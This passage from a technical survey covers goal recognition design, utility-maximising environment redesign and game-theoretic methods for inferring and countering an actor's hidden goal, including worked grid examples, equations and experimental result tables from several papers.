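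The designer can now improve the sensors as well as the layout. Better sensors don't lengthen anyone's route, and Keren and colleagues prove that they never increase the wcd. When the researchers hid some actions in the intrusion-detection problems, adding sensors lowered the wcd in 71% of cases, but blocking actions still had no effect.

### Actions with random outcomes

A robot whose wheels slip could fail to move any number of times, so the largest possible number of steps before its goal is known may be infinite. Wayllace, Hou and colleagues therefore measured expected cost in *Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes* (2016). They modelled the environment as an MDP and, for every pair of goals, looked for the behaviour optimal for both that had the highest expected cost before the goals required different actions. Their wcd was the largest of these costs. If each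 move on the grid in the running example succeeds with probability 0.9, the wcd is 4 / 0.9, or about 4.4.

A year later, *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) showed that this definition can give a wcd that is too low. In the paper's example (goals renamed here), an actor has one of three goals, X, Y or Z. Its first action takes it to state s₁ or state s₂ with equal probability. In s₁, the best action is the same for Y and Z but different for X. In s₂, it is the same for X and Z but different for Y. An actor with goal Z can therefore always take two steps without revealing its goal, so the wcd should be 2.

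The 2016 definition gives 1.5 because it considers one pair of goals at a time. For X and Z, the ambiguity lasts one step if the actor lands in s₁ and two if it lands in s₂, which averages 1.5. For Y and Z, the outcomes are reversed, so the average is also 1.5. For X and Y, it is only 1. No single pair accounts for an actor whose goal is mistaken for one goal in s₁ and another in s₂.

The replacement, all-goals wcd, keeps track of every goal that is still possible. Each state s is combined with a set H of goals that fit the actor's behaviour so far. Let H<sub>a</sub> be the goals for which action a is optimal in s. With a cost of one unit per action, the largest expected number of ambiguous steps still to come is

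V(s, H) = max<sub>a</sub> Σ T(s′ | s, a) [1 + V(s′, H ∩ H<sub>a</sub>)].

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over actions that leave at least two goals in H ∩ H<sub>a</sub>. If no action does, V is zero. The all-goals wcd is the value of V at the start, when H contains every candidate. The set H is necessary because the goals still possible in a state depend on the route the actor took to it.

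With only two goals, the old and new definitions always agree. In the 2017 experiments, they gave the same figure in most problems with more goals, so the error was seldom large. The new version was usually much faster to calculate, because it requires solving one larger problem instead of going through the shared policies of every pair of goals. In a 32-by-32 room with three goals, finding the best single action to block took 140 seconds instead of more than ten hours.

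### Training a model to predict wcd

All these methods must calculate what the actor might do for each goal, and repeat the calculation for every change they test. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, address both the amount of computation this takes and the assumption that the actor behaves near-optimally. Their actor can be any model that produces a policy for a given environment, including a neural network trained on human moves. They define wcd as the number of initial steps that the modelled actor would take identically for every goal.

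They generated 150,000 random grids, calculated the wcd of each and trained a neural network to predict it from the layout. They also use the network to calculate how a small change in each cell would affect the prediction. The design program makes the allowed change with the largest predicted reduction in wcd and repeats this until no further change seems worthwhile. A penalty for each change limits how many it makes. Since the program only needs the network's predictions, it can also unblock cells or move objects around a kitchen.

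The researchers compared the new method with exhaustive search, Keren's pruned search and two greedy searches, one using the true wcd and the other the predicted wcd. At each step, a greedy search makes the single change that helps most. On 6-by-6 grids with optimal actors, all the methods reduced wcd by similar amounts, but with the largest budget the new method took about 0.2 seconds and exhaustive search about 2 seconds. On 13-by-13 grids, the exhaustive and pruned searches did not finish any grid within an hour. The new method reduced wcd more than either greedy search. It was at least three times as fast as greedy search with predicted wcd for large budgets, and several orders of magnitude faster than greedy search with true wcd.

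It also worked for simulated actors who overvalue immediate rewards. These actors discount a reward t steps away by a factor of 1 / (1 + 8t), so they may leave an efficient path to collect a small reward nearby.

Kasumba and colleagues then tested the method on 200 online workers, who played navigation games on 6-by-6 grids. They trained a network on about 70,000 of the workers' moves. It predicted 84% of new players' moves correctly, compared with 71% for a model that always takes a shortest path. The researchers conclude that people deviate substantially from optimal behaviour, but some of the difference in accuracy may come from ties. When two moves are equally efficient, a shortest-path model can predict the wrong one even though the player has made no mistake.

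In a second experiment, another 200 workers played on 30 grids. Each worker saw either the original grids or one of three redesigned sets, with up to 20 changes per grid. The researchers counted how many moves overlapped between players with different goals, and tested how well a Bayesian recogniser could infer the goal from the first part of each player's path. The new method did best on both measures when it used the network trained on human moves, ahead of the version that assumed optimal actors.

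This is good evidence that a model of real behaviour helps a designer, but the conditions were favourable. Twenty changes is a lot on a grid of 36 cells, and the formulation limits the number of changes but does not require routes to stay as short as before. The recogniser also used the same behaviour model as the designer. Each player saw only their own goal, with the other shown as a blocked cell, so they had no reason or opportunity to disguise where they were going.

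### Beyond the worst case

Minimising wcd can lead a designer to overlook useful changes. Suppose the designer of the running grid can block only one action and chooses the upward move from E3. An actor going to B1 now reveals its goal on the first step, but the wcd is still 4 because of A5 and C5. If the three goals are equally likely and actors choose among shortest paths at random, the average number of ambiguous steps falls from 2.8 to 2.5. With all three of Ang's blocks it falls to 1.2.

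Wayllace and colleagues proposed expected-case distinctiveness (ecd) for such cases. It gives each goal a prior probability and averages over the actor's possible actions instead of taking the worst case. In one of their 4-by-12 grids, no single block could lower the wcd below 10, but one lowered the ecd from 10 to 8.9. They suggest using ecd to choose between designs with the same wcd. Neither measure improved in several other sets of problems, where each goal had only one or two optimal policies and blocking any part of them would have made the goal harder to reach.

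The two measures suit different designers. Someone helping visitors find their way probably cares about the typical visitor and can estimate which destinations are popular. A guard may care more about the worst case, since an intruder could deliberately choose the most ambiguous path. Even for the guard, wcd may be the wrong measure if the intruder would accept a longer path than θ allows. Ang and colleagues instead choose blocks by their effect on the outcome of a game.

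The observer can also wait to act until the actor arrives. In *Goal Recognition Design*, a 2020 survey, Keren, Gal and Karpas describe observers who ask the actor questions, provoke it into revealing its intentions or look for particular facts while it is acting. They found no work that combined such measures with changes made in advance. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* shows the value of choosing what to observe through an example in which the observer can place a single monitor in one cell. A well-placed monitor provides evidence even if the actor never triggers it, because an actor heading for one of the goals would probably have triggered it.

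A designer can also influence behaviour through incentives, without blocking anything. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies how to choose incentives that make different kinds of actors behave more differently. For example, an exam can be designed to better separate students of different proficiency. This approach could help where the designer controls rewards but not the layout, provided that the actors respond to the incentives as the model predicts.

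## Designing the environment for an actor whose reward the designer shares

Designers often change an environment to help whoever acts in it, rather than to find out what that actor wants. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) gives the example of Amazon, which improved its warehouse robots' performance by changing the warehouse layout, covering skylights to reduce glare, and repositioning the air conditioning.

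Keren, Pineda and colleagues formalised this task as equi-reward utility-maximising design (ER-UMD) in *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments* (2017). "Equi-reward" means that the designer and the actor have the same reward function. The designer looks for the changes to the environment that let the actor collect the most reward, within limits such as a budget.

In ER-UMD, the designer and the actor share a utility function, and the designer knows the actor's reward function from the start. The method does not recognise goals, and it involves no candidate goals, observations or posterior. It appears in accounts of goal recognition because the same researchers worked on goal recognition design (GRD) and linked the two. In *Redesigning Stochastic Environments for Maximized Utility*, Keren, Gal and colleagues (2017) proposed a wider framework, utility-maximising design,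 that includes ER-UMD and GRD as special cases, with the designer's and actor's utilities being independent in GRD. A 2020 survey of GRD by three of the researchers (Keren and colleagues, 2020) listed 14 models, and ER-UMD was not among them.

### The design problem

An ER-UMD problem has six components. The table applies them to a small invented problem based on the paper's example of a vacuum-cleaning robot in a living room. To reach a patch of dirt, the robot needs four moves that always work and one across a slippery cell. Each try at crossing succeeds with probability 0.25, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The designer can lay a high-friction tile on the slippery cell or move a chair that forces the robot into a detour of two moves.

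| Component | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| ε₀ | Initial environment: states, actions, transition probabilities and starting state | The room as it is |
| R | Reward function | −1 for every attempted move |
| γ | Discount factor | 1 (no discounting) |
| Δ | Single changes the designer can make | Lay the tile, move the chair |
| F | The environment that results from each change | The tile raises 0.25 to 0.8; moving the chair saves two moves |
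| Φ | Which sequences of changes are allowed | At most one change |

The changes form a sequence because their order can matter. For instance, a designer can add a docking station only after adding a power outlet.

Write ε<sub>δ</sub> for the environment after a sequence of changes δ, and V*(ε) for the expected total reward of an actor who follows an optimal policy in environment ε. The designer has to find

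δ* = argmax V*(ε<sub>δ</sub>), taken over all sequences δ that Φ allows.

If several sequences do equally well, the designer prefers the cheapest.

An action that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so the robot needs 4 + 1/0.25 = 8 moves on average in the original room. The tile lowers this to 4 + 1/0.8 = 5.25, and moving the chair lowers it to 2 + 4 = 6, so the designer should lay the tile. This assumes that the robot knows about the change and plans optimally, because a robot that keeps avoiding the cell that used to be slippery gains nothing from the tile.

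GRD designers mostly remove actions, but removing an action cannot help an optimal actor, who was already free not to use it. ER-UMD designers instead add options or make existing ones more reliable. The pruning shortcut from GRD assumes that designers only remove actions, so Keren and colleagues proposed two other ways to avoid testing every possible sequence.

### Turning design into planning

Since the designer and the actor share a reward, a single planner can choose both the changes to the environment and the actor's actions. Keren and colleagues' translation, DesignComp, adds the designer's changes to the actor's Markov decision process (MDP) as extra actions and divides the resulting problem into a design stage and an execution stage.

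In the design stage, the planner can use only design actions. Each one either changes the initial state, for example by moving a chair, or enables a new action. The MDP represents the tile as a second version of the move across the slippery cell. This version succeeds with probability 0.8, and the robot can use it only after the planner has laid the tile. A counter tracks the budget. A zero-cost start action then ends the design stage and makes the robot's own actions available.

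An ordinary MDP solver can now find an optimal policy for the whole problem. In the example, the policy is to lay the tile, start, and then take the usual route. Its expected cost is 5.25, the same as the robot's expected cost in the best modified room. The researchers say that this equality holds in general, so the design actions in an optimal policy solve the original design problem.

If design actions carry no penalty, the solver may add useless changes up to the budget. A small penalty on each change prevents this, but the solver may then leave out a change whose benefit is smaller than the penalty. The loss is at most the penalty times the budget. In the experiments the penalty was 0.0001 per change, so with three changes the actor could lose at most 0.0003.

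The same method would not work directly for GRD. A planner that chose both the changes and the actor's moves to minimise worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) would plan for an actor who is trying to reveal its goal, but the actor in GRD only wants to reach it.

### Searching for the best change

DesignComp works with any suitable solver, but the solver treats the designer's choices like any other actions, even though they have no random outcomes and all come before the actor's first move. The second method, Best First Design, uses both properties by searching through sequences of changes and solving a separate MDP for each modified environment it needs to evaluate.

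The algorithm keeps a list of design entries and execution entries. A design entry is a sequence of changes that the search could still extend, with an estimate of the best result achievable from there. An execution entry is a finished design, with the actor's true expected reward in it. The algorithm repeatedly takes the most promising entry from the list. If it is a design entry, the algorithm adds its possible extensions to the list, along with an execution entry if Φ allows the design as it stands. If it is an execution entry, the search stops and returns that design.

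The estimates come from a heuristic, a quick calculation used in place of the full one. The search is certain to return an optimal design if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never underestimates the achievable reward or, when the quantity is a cost, never overestimates that cost.

Keren and colleagues obtain such estimates by applying the changes to an easier version of the environment. One simplification lets the actor choose the outcome of each action instead of leaving it to chance. Another keeps facts true even when an action would make them false, so no action undoes anything useful. An actor can do at least as well in the easier version, before or after a change, so the estimates are admissible.

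In the robot example, choosing the outcome means never slipping. The heuristic therefore counts the slippery cell as one ordinary move:

| Change | True expected cost | Estimate without slipping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 |
| Lay the tile | 5.25 | 5 |
| Move the chair | 6 | 3 |

The search tries the chair first because its estimate, 3, is the lowest. It calculates the chair's true cost, 6, and puts the chair back on the list with that value. The tile now has the lowest value on the list, an estimate of 5, so the search calculates its true cost too. The result, 5.25, is lower than everything else on the list, so the search returns the tile.

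If the heuristic had wrongly estimated the tile at 7, the search would have stopped at the chair. Optimistic mistakes only slow the search, though sometimes by a lot. The simplified room has no slipping, so the heuristic assigns no benefit to the tile. In a room with ten pieces of furniture that each seem to save a move or two, the search would evaluate all ten before the tile.

### Results on planning problems

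Keren and colleagues tested the methods on five sets of problems from international planning competitions and on their own vacuum robot. For each domain they created ten small problems and allowed one, two or three changes. The table gives the average reduction in expected cost, with the number of problems solved in brackets.

| Domain | Changes available to the designer | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
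| Box deliveries | Relocate a truck; make wrong destinations less likely | 28% (8) | 42% (8) | 44% (7) |
| Stacking blocks | Make dropped blocks less likely | 21% (6) | 24% (3) | 24% (3) |
| Exploding blocks | Make dropped blocks less likely | 42% (10) | 42% (9) | 42% (9) |
| Driving with flat tyres | Add spare tyres; make flat tyres less likely | 44% (9) | 51% (8) | 54% (6) |
| Elevators | Add a shaft; make falls less likely | 22% (9) | 24% (7) | 18% (1) |
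| Vacuum robot | Move or remove furniture; lay friction tiles | 15% (8) | 17% (6) | – (0) |

The reductions range from 15% to 54%, so a few well-chosen changes can help a lot. Each average covers only the problems solved with that budget, so the columns are hard to compare. A larger budget can't make the best design worse, yet the average reduction for elevators falls from 24% to 18% because only one problem remains in the average.

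The paper reports computational savings of up to 30% over exhaustive search, but its running-time table shows larger ones. With one change in the box deliveries, the average time fell by 57%, from 158.4 for the fastest exhaustive version to 68.2 for Best First Design. The fastest version of the new methods took over 30% less time than the fastest exhaustive version in 12 of the 16 cases where exhaustive search solved any problems.

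They were not always faster, however. For flat tyres with three changes, the fastest exhaustive version and DesignComp both took 136.5, while Best First Design took 188.3. The savings also depended on a second heuristic, which the MDP solver used to estimate costs within each environment. In the box deliveries with one change, Best First Design saved less than 1% when this second heuristic was zero for every state.

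DesignComp was the faster method for exploding blocks. Keren and colleagues suggest that this is because the simplified environment leaves out harmful effects, including explosions. As with the friction tile, the heuristic then doesn't account for the benefit of the changes the designer is considering.

For larger problems, the researchers used a faster, approximate planner, which doesn't guarantee an optimal design. Redesign usually lowered the expected cost or raised the probability of reaching the goal. In the exploding-blocks problems, two changes raised that probability by 0.50. In the elevator problems, a single change cut the expected cost by 25% but lowered the probability of reaching the goal by 0.33. An approximate planner may use a new option badly, so the argument that extra options can't hurt no longer applies.

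### Simplifying the changes instead of the environment

*Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2019) proposed a heuristic that simplifies the changes. The search estimates the value of a change by calculating the value of a "dominating modification", another change that is certain to be at least as good.

One way to find such a change is to imagine a better version of the original. A tile that reduces the chance of slipping from 50% to 10% is no better than an imaginary one that reduces it to zero. Another way, called padding, is to add more changes. The researchers divide the robot's room into zones and estimate the value of removing one piece of furniture by removing all the furniture in its zone. This estimate applies to every piece in the zone, so the search calculates it once and stores it. If clearing a whole zone would hardly help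 the robot, the search can put off every change there.

Padding gives admissible estimates if the order of the changes does not matter and no change makes the actor worse off. Both conditions hold when every change only adds actions and leaves the existing ones as they were. Removing a chair is such a change if it only lets the robot enter another cell. It may not be if the robot can now slip into a corner and get stuck, because an existing move can then end badly.

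The 2019 tests used versions of the same six domains, with budgets of up to five changes and a 20-minute limit. On vacuum problems with three changes, counting only those that all the methods solved, exhaustive search took an average of 230 seconds, the 2017 heuristic 29 seconds and padding with stored values 6 seconds. On block-stacking problems with four changes, DesignComp examined an average of about 795,000 design nodes (points in the search that represent sequences of changes), while the fastest version with stored values examined about 1,900.

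These improvements made larger problems solvable, but problem size was still a limit. Only the versions with stored values solved any elevator problems with four changes, and they solved 30% of them. No method solved a box-delivery problem with more than two changes.

### When the stated goal leaves something out

ER-UMD relies on a reward function that describes what both parties want, but a person who gives a robot a goal may leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps. The person expects it to use a watering can and doesn't know it can use a hose. The robot chooses the hose because that is the optimal plan for the goal it was given, splashes the lamps and starts a fire.

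Sikes and colleagues have the designer compare the final state the person expects with the one the robot brings about, and count the facts that are true in only one of them. The person may have any of several plans in mind, so the designer calculates the largest and smallest possible differences, then looks for the lowest-cost changes to the environment that bring both below chosen limits. If the largest possible difference is zero, the robot's final state is certain to match what the person expected.

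In the greenhouse, the designer can remove the hose. An ER-UMD designer who knew only the stated goal and the cost of each action would see no reason to do so, since it would remove the robot's lowest-cost plan. Adding the fire to the reward function would also solve the problem, but someone would have to anticipate the fire. Choosing to remove the hose instead requires a model of what the person believes about the robot, which Sikes and colleagues assume the designer has.

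### When a helpful change hides the goal

A change that helps the actor can also make its goal harder to recognise. In the hall below, a robot starts in D3 and has to clean either X or Y. A cupboard blocks the middle of the hall.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | X | | Y | |
| **B** | | wall | | wall | |
| **C** | | wall | cupboard | wall | |
| **D** | | | start | | |

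The shortest route to X takes six moves along the left side, and the shortest route to Y takes six along the right. The first move reveals the goal, so the wcd is 0. If the designer removes the cupboard, the robot can go straight up for three moves and then turn left or right. Each route now takes four moves, but the first three are the same, so the wcd rises to 3.

An ER-UMD designer would remove the cupboard whichever of the two goals the robot had, while a GRD designer would leave it. If the hall had been open from the start, a GRD designer following the 2014 rule could not put the cupboard there, because that would lengthen both routes.

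Some changes matter to only one of the two designers. The barrier in the airport hall saves passengers no steps, so an ER-UMD designer would have no reason to install it. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024) presents a search method that accepts many design objectives, including keeping goals private or making airport passengers walk past shops. But the method changes environments only by removing actions, so it could not add the shortcut through the robot's hall.

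The hall also shows why the simplified-environment heuristic can fail for GRD. Suppose the cupboard is gone but C3 is slippery, and the robot gets into it with probability 0.25 per try. The middle route now has an expected cost of 4 + 3 = 7, so an optimal robot still uses the sides and the true wcd is 0. A heuristic that ignores slipping gives the middle route a cost of 4, which makes it look best, and so estimates the wcd at 3. Because the designer wants a low wcd, this overestimate could lead the search to reject a good design.

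The general reason, according to Keren and colleagues, is that simplifying the environment may change which policies are optimal. This does no harm in ER-UMD, because a new best policy can only raise the estimated reward. But in GRD the designer's result depends on which policies the actor finds optimal, and making the actor's task easier can make that result worse. Keren and colleagues say the 2019 heuristics have the same limitation.

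A designer who cares about both objectives could maximise the actor's reward and use Φ to forbid any design whose wcd is too high. With a limit of 2, the cupboard would have to stay. The designer would then have to calculate the wcd of each finished design as well as solve its MDP. In *Better Environments for Better AI* (2023), Keren wrote that her work had so far treated better recognition and better performance as separate objectives, and that she intended to develop a framework combining them.

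## Adversarial inverse planning: infer the goal, then solve a game

A designer can change the layout only before the actor arrives. If a hostile actor is already moving, the observer must infer its target and stop it, while the actor plans around the observer's guards and patrols. The inverse planning methods described so far leave out this interaction because they model an actor that responds only to its surroundings.

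In *A Generative Game-Theoretic Framework for Adversarial Plan Recognition*, Le Guillarme, Mouaddib and colleagues (2015) replaced the planner with a set of games. Their system, PRESAGE, has one game for each candidate goal, in which an actor wants to achieve the goal and an observer wants to prevent it. The actor's strategy gives the likelihood for Bayes' rule. The observer's strategy is the response to use if that goal seems to be the true one. *Adversarial Intention Recognition as Inverse Game-Theoretic Planning for Threat Assessment*, a 2016 paper from the same group, named the approach after inverse planning.

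*Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and How, 2019) describes this line of work as having two phases. The observer first infers the probability of each hostile intention, then solves one game per intention to find a response. PRESAGE instead solves all the games in advance, because the observer needs the actor's strategies to make the inference.

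### One game for each goal

A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, is a Markov decision process with more than one player. In each state the players choose their actions simultaneously, and the combination determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. The games in PRESAGE have two players and are zero-sum.

PRESAGE first works out what each player can do in a given situation. A player can act on a target if it has the means, the target is within reach, and the target is vulnerable to the action. In the paper's example, an actor with a rifle is in range of the observer's force but not of a group of civilians, and has no bomb for a nearby bridge. Its only option is to shoot at the observer's force, with a success probability of 0.7. PRESAGE uses such options to map every situation that could follow. It then turns the map into a separate game for each goal, in which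 play ends wherever the actor achieves that goal.

A small invented game shows how the players choose. An actor heading for target X reaches a fork. The left road is the better route to X and earns the actor 4 points, while the right road earns 2. The observer can guard one road, and the actor earns nothing on a guarded road.

| | Observer guards left | Observer guards right |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor goes left** | 0 | 4 |
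| **Actor goes right** | 2 | 0 |

If the actor always went left, the observer would always guard the left road. The actor's max-min strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result, is to go left with probability 1/3. The actor then expects 4/3 points whichever road the observer guards. The observer's best strategy is to guard the left road with probability 2/3, which limits the actor's expected score to 4/3. The two strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

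In a longer game, each choice also affects later states. Le Guillarme and colleagues handle this with an algorithm that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It finds values V(s) that satisfy

V(s) = val [ R(s, a, d) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a, d) V(s′) ],

where a is the actor's action and d the observer's. The expression in brackets gives one entry of a table like the one above for every pair of actions, and "val" is the equilibrium value of that table. The algorithm starts with a guess for V, solves the table in each state, and repeats this with the new values until they settle. The resulting strategies are stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state.

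To infer the goal, the observer takes each possible goal and multiplies the probabilities that its equilibrium strategy gives to the actor's moves. Suppose the actor in the example could also be heading for target Y, which is better reached by the right road. An actor heading for Y would go left with probability 2/3, compared with 1/3 for an actor heading for X. With equal priors, if the observer sees the actor go left, the posterior probabilities are 1/3 for X and 2/3 for Y. Ordinary inverse planning would favour X, because left is the better road to X.

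PRESAGE uses only a fixed number of recent moves in this calculation. If the actor changes its goal, the moves it made toward the old goal eventually stop affecting the result.

### Acting on the best guess or waiting for certainty

Le Guillarme and colleagues tested PRESAGE in a simulated urban battle with six possible targets. The actor's force can move, attack or do nothing. The observer's force has similar options and protects the target by destroying the actor. The actor receives 200 points for destroying its target and 50 for destroying the observer's force, and loses 100 if the observer destroys it.

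They compared two rules for using the posterior. With the first, the observer always plays the best response to the currently most likely goal. With the second, it waits until one goal has probability 1. The table shows how often the observer recognised the goal before the actor achieved it, in 100 runs of 100 simulated battles.

| True target | Act on the best guess | Wait for certainty |
|---|---|---|
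| 1 | 98.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 42.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80.4% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 89.2% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Targets 2 and 4 were the hardest to recognise because the best strategies for attacking them resemble those for other targets. Acting on the best guess helped most for these targets. Le Guillarme and colleagues suggest that an early response makes the actor's behaviour less ambiguous and so can improve recognition.

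Acting on the best guess also did better on average at stopping the attack than waiting or following any of four simpler rules, such as defending the target nearest the actor. Only an observer who knew the true goal from the start did better. Waiting was sometimes better for targets 3 and 6.

The simulated actor was strictly rational, as the recogniser assumed, so the tests don't show how well PRESAGE would handle an actor who makes mistakes. But the inference step can use any strategy written as a policy, so an analyst could add less rational strategies to the library.

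Other researchers combine recognition and response without solving a game. In *Counterplanning in Real-Time Strategy Games through Goal Recognition*, the observer infers the opponent's goal and looks for the landmarks that every plan to reach that goal must pass through. A planner then finds a way to block the opponent at one of them.

### Spending a budget to lengthen the actor's route

In network interdiction, an observer with a limited budget blocks roads or slows travel on them to lengthen an actor's route. The traditional version assumes that the observer knows the actor's destination and spends the whole budget at once. The actor then takes the shortest remaining route.

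Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Observation and Decision Making*, studied an observer who can see where the actor is but doesn't know where it is going. At each stage, the observer updates the posterior over the destinations, spends part of the budget near the actor, and lets the actor choose a new route. Let c<sub>k</sub> be the length of road k, d<sub>k</sub> the extra length if the observer interdicts it, and r<sub>k</sub> the cost of doing so. The observer sets x<sub>k</sub> to 1 for each road it interdicts and 0 for the others, and solves

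max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> Σ (c<sub>k</sub> + x<sub>k</sub>d<sub>k</sub>) y<sub>k</sub>, subject to Σ r<sub>k</sub>x<sub>k</sub> ≤ R<sub>τ</sub>,

where R<sub>τ</sub> is the budget for stage τ. This is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with another inside it. The observer chooses x to make the route long, and the actor then chooses y to make it short.

The posterior enters through the constraints on y. One unit of flow leaves the actor's current position, P(G | O) of it ends at each destination G, and the flow into every other junction equals the flow out. We can read y<sub>k</sub> as the probability that the actor uses road k. The inner minimum is then the length of the shortest route to each destination, averaged over the posterior.

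On the example grid with Ang's three blocks, an actor in E3 can only go left or right. Suppose the observer can add 2 to the length of one of these moves. Delaying the left move lengthens the route to B1, and delaying the right move lengthens the routes to A5 and C5. If the three goals are equally likely, the observer should delay the right move, which raises the expected route length from 5 to 6.33, compared with 5.67 for delaying the left move. If B1 has a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the observer should delay the left move, which gives an expected length of 6.2 instead of 5.8.

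Standard solvers can't handle a maximum with a minimum inside it, so Xu and colleagues replace the inner problem with its dual, an equivalent maximisation problem. The dual gives each junction i a number π<sub>i</sub>, with π = 0 at the actor's position. The combined problem is

max<sub>x,π</sub> Σ P(G | O) π<sub>G</sub>, subject to π<sub>j</sub> − π<sub>i</sub> ≤ c<sub>k</sub> + x<sub>k</sub>d<sub>k</sub> for every road k from i to j,

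with the same budget limit. The constraints stop π<sub>G</sub> from exceeding the shortest distance to G, and maximising pushes it up to that distance. Since both choices are now part of one maximisation, an ordinary mixed-integer solver can find the answer.

The posterior comes from a particle filter, which keeps 300 guesses about the actor's goal and gives more weight to those that fit the latest sighting. The guesses also determine the budget for each stage, so the observer spends little when they differ and more when they agree.

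Xu and colleagues tested the method on a map of Chicago's roads with 933 junctions, 2,950 roads and three possible destinations. The simulated actor chose its moves with some randomness, and the observer missed one sighting in five. The comparison method allocated the whole budget at the start, based on the prior. The table gives the average length of the actor's route.

| | Goal stays the same | Goal changes once |
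|---|---|---|
| No interdiction | 1,384 | 2,629 |
| Whole budget at the start | 1,522 | 2,742 |
| Recognition with spending in stages | 1,678 | 2,904 |

The new method added more than twice as much length as the old one, and did better in 92% of the runs with a fixed goal and 95% of those where the goal changed. Some of the gain may come from using resources near the actor as it moves, which requires knowing only its position. A comparison with an observer that uses its resources in stages but never updates the prior would show how much recognition contributes.

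### Making the goal clearer as well as the route longer

Xu and colleagues' program lengthens the route without trying to make the goal clearer. Xu and Yin (2019), in *Goal Identification Control Using an Information Entropy-Based Goal Uncertainty Metric*, pursue both aims. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ P(G | O) log P(G | O),

which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely. Each road receives a score based on how uncertain the goal would be after the actor took it, compared with the other roads from the same junction. In the airport hall, the step straight ahead scores 0.32 and the turns to either side score 0. The observer's program then multiplies the delay d<sub>k</sub> by one plus the score, which favours interdicting ambiguous roads. The scores assume equal priors, so they ignore anything the actor has already revealed.

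On a 51-junction part of the Chicago map, Xu and Yin also tested a version in which the actor prefers ambiguous roads. The actor's route included between 56% and 91% of the delay that the observer placed on the roads, depending on the goals. The effect on recognition was smaller, and by their measure the observer became 80% confident of the true goal sooner by an average of between 2% and 20% of the route length.

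In *Goal Recognition Control under Network Interdiction Using a Privacy Information Metric*, Luo and colleagues use min-entropy, the negative logarithm of the highest posterior probability. Unlike ordinary entropy, it depends only on how likely the observer's best guess is to be right. They calculate the information leaked by an action as the initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains afterward, and include this leakage in the program as an additional path cost.

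### Actors who work against recognition

Shen and How object that the two-phase approach does not account for actors who work against recognition, for example by deceiving the observer. By the time the observer chooses which game to play, a deceptive actor may already have misled it about the goal. Le Guillarme and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave deception and concealment for future work.

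The fork in the road shows that solving a game for each goal doesn't remove the problem. In the game for X, the observer knows that the actor is heading for X, so the actor often avoids the better road. A real observer who considers X and Y equally likely can do no better than guard each road half the time. An actor heading for X then expects 2 points from going left and 1 from going right, so it should always go left. After that move, PRESAGE would give Y a probability of 2/3. The actor misleads the observer just by taking its best road, because PRESAGE solves each game as if the observer knew the goal.

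The interdiction program has a similar weakness. Its actor responds to delays but doesn't consider how its steps affect the observer's posterior. A real actor with time to spare could start towards the wrong destination and turn back once the observer had used up its budget. The observer's rule for using the budget may even encourage this, since a convincing feint makes the observer more confident and so more willing to use it. Xu and colleagues note that an actor might change its goal to deceive, but in their simulations the goal changes at random, regardless of what the observer believes.

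The main argument for keeping two stages is that each is much easier to solve than a single game covering both. PRESAGE can solve its games separately and in advance, and then update the posterior with only a few multiplications. In a single game, the players would also have to reason about what the observer believes and how each move might change it. Shen and How point out that models in which agents reason about each other's beliefs can become computationally intractable. They also doubt that an equilibrium is always the best answer, because it prepares the observer for a perfect opponent and may make poor use of a good model of a less capable one. They instead train the observer against simulated actors with varying degrees of deception.

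The two-stage approach also suits hostile actors who don't know that anyone is tracking them. For example, a smuggler may drive around roadblocks without knowing that a drone is following the car. Such a smuggler responds to delays but has no reason to feint, which is what the interdiction program assumes. PRESAGE better fits a cautious actor who fears that the observer already knows its target. At the fork, such an actor might prefer a guaranteed average of 4/3 points to a chance of 4, since always going left would earn nothing against an observer who had learned the goal.

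## Stochastic games in which the goal is hidden

The two-stage methods solve a separate game for each candidate goal, as though the observer already knew the goal. The alternative is a single game in which only the actor knows the goal, so the analyst solves for the actor's behaviour and the observer's inference together.

Lisý and colleagues applied this approach to attacks on a computer network in 2012. Their actor carries out a plan one action at a time. At each step the observer chooses a sensor setting and receives a report of the action, though the report may be wrong. The actor's payoff is the value of the plan divided by one plus the number of actions the observer identifies correctly. A plan with a value of 86 therefore gives the actor a payoff of 43 if the observer identifies one action correctly, and about 29 if it identifies two.

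Such games quickly become too large to solve exactly. With five choices for each player and ten moves, the full game tree has more than 10<sup>20</sup> positions. Lisý and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays the game against itself millions of times and gradually favours the choices that have done well. They expected this to converge to an equilibrium but had no full proof. In tests with over 150,000 possible plans, the observer ranked the true plan first in 38.6% of runs, and its median rank was fifth. Of the five plans tested, the observer did worst against the one that the program's simulated actor chose least often.

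### The rules and rewards

Ang and colleagues studied a simpler game, in which the observer sees every move. Chance selects a target G with prior probability P(G), and only the actor learns which one. At each step, the actor moves to a neighbouring position on a graph while the observer simultaneously chooses one candidate target to protect. The game is zero-sum, and the table gives the observer's reward for one step.

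| | Actor moves elsewhere | Actor reaches its target |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer protects a wrong target** | d | d − u |
| **Observer protects the right target** | d + q | d + q − u |

The actor loses d with each step and gains u on arrival. The observer gains q for each step it spends protecting the right target, and it can switch targets at every step.

The actor can't see which target the observer is protecting, and neither player sees the score. If the observer could see the score, it would know at once whether it had chosen the right target.

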